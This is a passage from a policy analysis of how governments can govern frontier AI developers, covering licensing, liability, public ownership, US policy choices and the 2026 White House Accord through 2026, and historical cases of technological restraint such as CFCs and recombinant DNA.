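A government could also abuse the power to block a release. The Pentagon dispute makes it easy to imagine a president refusing approval to a company that had criticised him. Amodei would limit the power to four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. But Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, which makes it harder to keep a licensing body independent. She suggests that Congress write specific duties and deadlines into the law, with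 default rules that take effect if the agency misses one of the deadlines.

Opponents of licensing can also argue that it favors large companies, which can afford the tests more easily than new competitors. A high compute threshold would reduce this problem by exempting small developers. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire wants the US government to be able to test models before deployment, as it does medicines. He points out that developers' decisions to hold back dangerous models are currently "purely voluntary".

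### Courts and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm after it has happened. A company that expects to pay for the damage its products cause has a reason to prevent that damage, which reduces the externality that makes racing attractive. Under American negligence law, an injured person can already sue a company that failed to take reasonable care. A revised EU directive makes companies liable for defective software as they are for other defective products, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The European Commission has dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

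Liability works best when the harm is moderate and the cause is clear. Someone injured by an AI agent has to show what went wrong inside a system that even its developer doesn't fully understand. They may also have to show whether the fault lay with the developer or with a company that built a product on its model. The Beyer-Jacobs bill would make some of these claims easier by spelling out what developers are liable for.

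The threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to guard against a catastrophe, because the damage would cost more than any company has to lose. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, almost nine times what Anthropic was worth when it went public.

Compulsory insurance could help cover damage somewhat beyond what a company could pay for itself. Insurers would charge more for careless practices, so companies would pay for risk before anything goes wrong. But insurers need reliable estimates to set premiums, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to base them on. They would probably also refuse to cover the worst cases without a government guarantee, which would shift part of the cost back to the public.

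A court can also order a company to stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

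The case is unusual because it seeks to stop several leading competitors at once. An order against all five would be close to a common rule for American frontier developers, though it would not bind Chinese ones.

The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it objects to. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a threat to its existing mission, which may help the nonprofits. But they would still have to persuade a judge that developing AI is an unfair business practice, and that a court should settle a question which legislatures are still debating. If the case reaches discovery, it could force the companies to disclose internal documents about the risks, even if the plaintiffs eventually lose.

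### Public ownership

A government can also own part or all of a developer, though a small stake may give it very little control. In August 2025, the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Ten percent of Anthropic would cost $150 billion at the valuation at which it went public.

A "golden share" is much cheaper, and gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the company, and can use it to prevent the closure of some plants. Chinese state bodies have taken 1% stakes in subsidiaries of technology companies such as Alibaba, reportedly to gain a say over content. A golden share in a frontier developer could in principle carry a veto over large training runs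 or releases, though neither government acquired these shares to make AI safer.

Full nationalisation would need a clearer legal basis. In 1952, President Truman seized American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Congress could authorise nationalisation, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly. The government could also start its own project and hire people away from the companies. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

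The main argument for public ownership is that it could end the race between companies. A single owner of all three developers in Gan's model would have no rival to beat and would bear all of the danger. It would also know what its researchers were building, which would solve much of the problem of foresight.

A state-owned developer might still race against other states. President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on safety tests because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. State ownership would not have removed that motive, and might even have strengthened it, because the same government would be the developer, the regulator and the main military customer.

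Public ownership would also concentrate power. A government with the only advanced AI systems could use them for surveillance or against its opponents, and no independent company could refuse to help, as Anthropic did. Amodei worries that AI cannot safely be left entirely to governments or to companies, so each needs checks on its power. He has an interest in keeping his company private, but the Pentagon dispute makes his worry hard to dismiss. A golden share with a narrow veto would carry less of this risk than a state monopoly, though it would do less to end the race.

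### Where the leverage runs out

Companies can threaten to leave a country that regulates them strictly. This is a problem for European regulators because American developers can keep selling almost everywhere else. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because a frontier developer would have to move or replace its researchers and huge data centres, and American export controls would still apply to many of the chips it needed abroad.

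Governments have more leverage over an open model before its release, while only the developer has the weights. After release, even a recall order from the European Commission can't remove the copies people have already downloaded, though governments still have some leverage over the chips needed to train the next model.

Governments also depend on the companies they are trying to influence. The Pentagon continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic just after labelling it a risk, and officials have since discussed using Mythos for sensitive work. Hegseth was able to threaten Anthropic partly because, as he told the company, he had many other suppliers. A government can use competition between developers to get something that at least one of them will provide. It would have less leverage if it wanted to slow them all down, because it couldn't punish them all by switching to another supplier.

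The United States and China can use nearly all of these powers over their own frontier developers, but far fewer of them over each other's. American law can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but can only make it harder for Moonshot to train one. The EU can set conditions for selling to Europeans, and the Netherlands and Taiwan have influence through ASML and TSMC. A country with a small market, no frontier developer and no part in the chip supply chain can decide how its hospitals and schools use AI, but it has almost no say in what the developers build.

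## Did governments lack warning, means or will?

Governance failure requires that an actor had warning and the means to act, but passed up a better feasible option. The US federal government is the most important government to test against these conditions, because most leading AI developers are American and it has more power over them than anyone else.

### Reasons to expect governments to be late

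David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy relies on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1900 foresaw that cars would cause traffic jams and smog, and by the time everyone could see these problems, whole suburbs depended on driving.

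Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" to describe technology changing faster than legislatures can write rules for it. The EU ran into this with its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Lawmakers had to add those rules during the negotiations, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

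The "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late, gives governments a third reason to wait.

All three are real difficulties, but none makes late action unavoidable. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A duty to report large training runs fits this advice well. The burden on developers is small, officials learn something from the reports, and a president can end the duty in a day, as Trump did. A legislature can reduce the pacing problem by letting an agency update the details, and the AI Act already lets the Commission change its compute threshold without a new law. Governments can also produce some of the evidence they are waiting for by paying people to test models.

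### What officials had been told

The public warnings began in earnest in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4. In May, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the United States license the most capable models. Two weeks later Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By November governments were issuing warnings themselves. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China signed, refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

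It was harder to know how soon any of this would matter. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

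Some forecasts were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd thinks it had reached $100 billion by July. A finance ministry that planned around that forecast would have been off by less than a year.

Forecasters still expected the bigger changes to be decades away. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. An official who consulted the experts that spring could therefore have concluded that there were two decades left to prepare.

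This gives officials a partial excuse. The heads of AI companies turned out to be closest to right, but they were also raising money, so an official who had trusted them over independent forecasters in 2024 would have looked gullible. Still, a median forecast is a poor guide to when to prepare. Someone whose median is 2050 thinks an earlier date is as likely as a later one, so a plan that is ready only by then has about an even chance of being too late. A government can also worry about a model that can break into a hospital's computers without expecting AI to surpass human professionals.

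The warnings of 2023 justified hiring testers, requiring reports and writing emergency plans, but not a detailed rulebook. By the summer of 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in, officials also had good reason to seek powers over testing and release. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed compulsory testing that July. According to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), his prepared speech blamed many of the country's worst security failures on officials who had seen a threat coming but waited for a crisis before acting.

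### Staff, speed and divided powers

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. The ordinary US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, and developers can offer good researchers several times that. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million.

Britain had the same problem and partly solved it. In 2023 it set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year. Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to The State of Brand, a website critical of Trump's AI policy. The United States is much richer than Britain and could have afforded a bigger testing body, which suggests that CAISI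 is small because it was a low priority, not because money was short.

Legislatures are usually slow, but they can act quickly. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2 trillion pandemic relief law eight days after the Senate majority leader introduced it. That speed required an emergency that every member could see, and AI hasn't yet caused one. A law creating a regulator also needs more careful drafting than one providing relief payments. Still, more than three years passed between Altman's testimony and the autumn of 2026, which is long enough to draft a law carefully.

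Divided powers are a better excuse. A president can't create a licensing agency alone, Congress needs both chambers to agree, and the states can regulate companies but not conduct foreign policy. These divisions have also stopped attempts to prevent regulation. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to ban state AI rules through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) recounts. Cruz and Trump kept trying to override the state laws, although Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* points out that no federal law existed to replace them.

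The executive branch had considerable power even without Congress. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "kill switch". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review process under Trump's order of June 2026 a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework for this process, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Since the government could do this much in private, it can't easily claim that it lacked the means to act publicly. It may have lacked the legal authority for a permanent scheme, but it could have asked Congress for one.

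### Washington's choices from 2025 to 2026

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed another, called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

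That July the administration published the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins "Winning the Race". Its introduction, which Chiang reproduces, sets out a vision of "global AI dominance". But the plan also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, fund research on controlling AI, and prepare for AI incidents. The administration therefore accepted at least part of the warning. It treated these tasks as jobs for government, and the plan applied mainly to federal agencies, not companies.

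In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of his order on pre-release reviews, citing America's lead over China, but he signed a voluntary version within weeks. He had a somewhat stronger measure ready and chose a weaker one. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, considered even the weaker version a big change. The State of Brand therefore went too far when it concluded from the cancellation that he objected to any oversight.

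Congress took more interest after the Hugging Face break-in. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, lists two bipartisan bills from late July, including an "AI Kill Switch Act" introduced within days of the news. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By 29 September, the two senators leading the talks, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had said that no committee would act before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

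### The White House Accord

That same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

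1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
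4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though it leaves open turning the four layers into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

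The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
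| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no deadline. The board meeting is only a goal.

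In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), published by Brookings, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had earlier criticized the administration's national AI policy on similar grounds in *The empty national AI policy framework*, writing that "power does not regulate itself". Google, Amazon and Meta donate to Brookings, so Brookings isn't simply repeating its donors' views.

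In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define independence or deal with conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would profit from stricter standards, but the gaps are real. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Financial auditing had this problem before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from the company for other services than for the audit, and Congress later restricted such arrangements.

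The Accord has one important advantage over the June order: its first layer covers training, so in principle it reaches models that a company never releases. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends them to the government. The Accord also lets every developer choose its own speed, which is why it didn't end the race in Gan's model.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force has 120 days from mid-October, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. It has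 also commissioned a report on three areas of risk, including control over models, after the government had already chosen its main response to those risks.

### The bill that one senator stopped

On the day of the signing, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have required developers to submit models for review. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 and explains that any single objection defeats such a request.

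The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Cruz's objection was not the only obstacle to this law. Unanimous consent is a shortcut, usually for bills that nobody opposes, and this one was so new that it didn't yet have a number. The House of Representatives would still have had to pass it, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, promised only to "continue to assess and further deliberate". Then a president who had just praised self-policing would have had to sign it. Cruz's complaint about haste was reasonable for a bill that would set up a new regulator. But two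 of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate before it left for the election.

Cruz also objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He says he shares the concerns about safety and is still working on his own bill about catastrophic risk. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for compulsory testing that same day, and had been pressing with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). So members of both parties supported legislation, but they agreed too little on what it should contain, and the people who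 controlled the agenda didn't treat it as urgent.

### The administration's case

The administration thinks AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and Trump vowed not to "stifle" it. It sees the main danger as the United States losing the benefits, and the military advantage, to China. Vance argued in Paris that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that safety rules requested by large established companies may benefit those companies more than the public.

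Supporters can point to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration regulated online commerce lightly and American companies came to dominate it. They can add that officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fifty sets of state rules would burden anyone trying to build a business. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies, several of them bitter rivals, made commitments under the Accord while Congress declined to debate a bill. Congress can still make those commitments law if they fail.

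This position is coherent, and its point about established companies is good, but it is a much better argument against detailed early rules than against preparing. Most of the internet's early failures were small enough to fix afterwards, which may not be true of a model that can attack thousands of networks at once. The administration also hasn't been consistently hands-off. It tried to punish Anthropic for restricting military uses of Claude, and its secret framework gives companies less certainty than a published law would.

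### How much does China explain?

The argument about competition with China is strongest against a rule that would slow American research but not Chinese research. Most of the proposed measures wouldn't do that. Warner's bill would have given officials access to a model for 45 days before its release, and the developer could have spent those days training its next model. The delay would reduce sales, which help pay for research, and might slightly slow the spread of American products abroad, but these effects would be fairly small. A larger testing centre, an emergency plan or a legal duty to report incidents would hardly slow anyone.

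The administration's conduct also suggests that rivalry wasn't its only concern. In January 2026 it made advanced Nvidia chips easier to sell to China, although compute is what Chinese developers most need. Officials have defended such sales by arguing that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which may be true. But someone who thinks a 45-day review would endanger America's lead should worry a lot about selling China better chips.

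Campaign money is another possible explanation. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict AI rules, announced more than $100 million in commitments in August 2025. Its backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, is a former managing partner of the firm. The best evidence of influence on a particular decision is that the June order's review window was shortened after Sacks and the industry objected.

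But AI companies' money doesn't all go to one side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. In June, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), AI companies proposed that the G7 governments share some oversight with them through common standards. Brookings wanted governments to accept the offer, include civil society and make the results enforceable. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a favourable decision after a donation doesn't prove that the money influenced the decision.

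The American economy has also come to depend on AI investment. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates how much growth would have been lost without AI, because the United States imports much of the equipment and some of the money would have been spent elsewhere. But few presidents would risk a fall in that investment before an election. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, and it gets worse with time. A rule that would have annoyed a few companies in 2023 could by 2026 have caused a fall in the stock market, where Anthropic was about to sell its shares.

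These motives are hard to separate because they all lead to the same policy. But someone who sincerely believed that early rules do harm would still want the government to learn quickly, so that later rules could be good. The Action Plan recommended this, but CAISI's budget suggests that it wasn't a high priority for the administration.

### Brussels, Beijing and Sacramento

Other governments faced the same world competition and made different choices.

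| Government | What it did | How it softened its approach |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Adopted binding rules for general-purpose models in 2024 | Proposed in 2025 to delay rules for high-risk uses |
| China | Adopted binding rules for public generative AI services in 2023 | Exempted research and internal use from them |
| California | Passed SB 53 in 2025 | Rejected a stricter bill in 2024 |
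| US federal government | Set up voluntary reviews and signed the Accord in 2026 | Revoked compulsory reporting in 2025 |

The EU is the most obvious comparison but not a very close one. It has few frontier developers, of which France's Mistral is the best known, so its rules mostly burden foreign companies. When European companies had something to lose, their governments behaved more like Washington. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final law kept binding duties. This is some evidence that national champions weaken governments' will to regulate but don't always prevent regulation.

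China has several developers near the frontier and is trying to catch up with the United States, which should make it even more reluctant to burden them. Yet since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024, so the requirement didn't stop the industry. American officials cite competition with China as a reason not to check AI services before the public can use them, even though China does this for many services. But China's rules are largely about controlling political content, so they don't show that Beijing was better prepared for a loss of control over AI. A one-party state can also impose such rules without persuading an opposition.

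California is probably the best comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there and the state depends heavily on their taxes. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for the largest models, including the ability to shut them down. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. So a government with a great deal to lose was able to pass a binding law, though a mild one. But California's choice was easier than the president's, because the state could leave competition with China to the federal government.

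An option was probably realistic if someone in a similar position took it. By that standard, the federal government could have kept a reporting duty, required companies to disclose incidents and paid for a larger testing centre. World competition didn't make their absence inevitable. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether any government could have slowed AI down. The EU, China and California all left developers free to train more capable models as fast as they liked, so none of them is an example of what happens to a government that limits the pace.

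## Have dangerous technologies been held back before?

No government has yet limited how fast AI may advance, so other technologies provide the best evidence on whether one could. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that this evidence leaves little hope for restraint. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and bans only delay this. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply there.

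### Why competition might make technology unstoppable

Scholars call this view technological determinism. Barnett and colleagues support it with cases of simultaneous discovery. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. Such cases are good evidence that one inventor's restraint achieves little, but weaker evidence about what happens when everyone capable of making something agrees not to.

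The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism called "military–economic adaptationism" in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies choose technologies for many reasons, but some technologies make them richer or better at fighting. Societies that pass these up tend to lose wars or markets unless they copy their rivals. Over time, most of the societies that remain are ones that adopted what worked, whether or not they liked it. People can therefore have real choices in one place over a few decades, even though competition settles the broad outcome over centuries.

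Japan seems to fit this pattern. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns as a case of restraint, though historians dispute how complete the ban was. Japan could safely neglect guns while it was at peace and nobody threatened to invade. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed within a few decades.

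Langdon Winner, another political scientist, blames rivalry much less. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes "technological drift", in which people suffer harms that they could have foreseen and limited, such as rising noise in cities. Winner thinks Western societies half-intend this, because they expect new technology to bring unplanned benefits and accept unplanned harms in return. He calls this "voluntary determinism". Once a society depends on a technology, it has to supply whatever the technology needs, as a country that runs on electricity must keep building power stations. Dafoe's mechanism would make an outcome close to inevitable, at least eventually, while Winner's drift is closer to a governance failure, because people could have looked ahead and preferred not to.

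Constructivists reply that society shapes technology at least as much as the reverse. Pinch and Bijker argue in *The social construction of facts and artefacts* that different social groups interpret the same device differently, and that its design settles only when the relevant groups consider their problem solved. Their best-known example is the bicycle, which UMSL's *The Social Construction* summarises. John Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Many people found it ugly, and sport cyclists didn't mind vibration, but they accepted it once it proved faster. What counted as a better tyre therefore depended on the rider. But the air tyre also succeeded because it helped people win races, so Dafoe could use the example to support his view too.

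In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago objects that nothing could prove them wrong. The Aztecs, for instance, put wheels on toys but built no carts. When people leave a technology unused like this, a determinist can always say that it wasn't important enough or that they will use it later. This is fair criticism of Barnett and colleagues' broadest claims, but they also make a narrower one that history can test. They say that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute. They accept that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, which is a large concession because pacing AI would only mean delaying it.

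Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in determinism has consequences even if the belief is wrong. In an assurance game, a developer that is certain its rivals will race has good reason to race too.

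### How common is restraint?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people slow down valuable technologies all the time. One of her examples is a US ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She also doubts that economic forces are as powerful as determinists suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

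Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has looked closely at three cases, which Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the experiments.
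- Safety rules made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build in the United States.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but no company did so until several vaccines already had approval.

These are enormous sums, but Korzekwa points out that it isn't clear who could have collected them. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and a month's head start might not have earned Pfizer much. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they build. Barnett and colleagues add that giving up nuclear power is relatively easy because a country can burn coal or gas instead.

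Lists of technologies that were held back can miss real cases and include false ones. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon that nobody built leaves fewer traces than one that somebody used. But such lists will also pick up projects that failed for other reasons. Maas's list includes the nuclear-powered aircraft, which was abandoned partly because of its cost. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sensibly separates its three investigated cases from a longer list of merely plausible ones, such as human genetic engineering, genetically modified crops and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

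### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared.

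The pause lasted only about seven months, but that was long enough to write rules. It cost little money because nobody was selling a product yet. Most of the researchers relied on public grants, so funders could easily enforce the guidelines. Commercial pressure soon tested the guidelines. In 1977 a Californian team competing to clone the gene for insulin used a piece of DNA that officials hadn't yet certified for the purpose. The breach came out within months, and the guidelines stayed in force.

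Restraint on human cloning has lasted. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and 19 European countries had signed a ban on cloning people by January 1998. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage. That is probably right, since a cloned genius would still have to grow up. Secrecy doesn't help much either, because a scientist who wants fame has to announce the birth. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace takes this as evidence that countries can arrive at similar limits without a treaty.

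### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs were cheap, useful chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that they would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but world production fell only briefly. In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to roughly halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Three years later they agreed to stop using them altogether. Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

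CFCs had substitutes, as determinists would expect, but for many uses they weren't ready in 1987. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more. The prospect of a rule that would also bind its competitors gave it a reason to resume. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. Restraint can therefore lead to substitutes as well as depend on them.

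The treaty also put pressure on countries to join by restricting their trade in CFCs with members if they stayed out. It gave poorer countries more time and money to adapt. Even when a factory was hidden, its emissions could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

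### Genetically modified crops

Some governments have restrained genetically modified (GM) crops much more than others. The United States mostly applied its existing laws on food, pesticides and plants, and farmers there began planting GM crops widely in 1996. The EU required specific approval for GM crops and approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. The scandal over "mad cow" disease had just taught Europeans to distrust official assurances about food, but no accident with a GM crop explains the difference.

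Kim uses these rules to show that governments can set terms for a technology they don't own. But such terms have limited reach. European farmers still grow very little GM food, but farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares of GM crops, and the EU imports GM soya to feed its animals. Inspectors can identify GM seed with a DNA test, yet Brazilian farmers still smuggled in GM soya seed from Argentina until their government gave in and legalised the harvest in 2003.

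Europe could refuse GM crops without other countries' agreement because its neighbours' maize didn't threaten it, whereas an AI model escaping from a foreign data centre might. Europe gave up some cheaper harvests by refusing the crops, and many scientists think that was a mistake.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of restraint, since they offered a huge military advantage and had no real substitute. The United States began its bomb project for fear that Germany would get there first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else carried on, even though the race that had justified the work was over.

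In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Fear and poor information then led both sides to build more weapons. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

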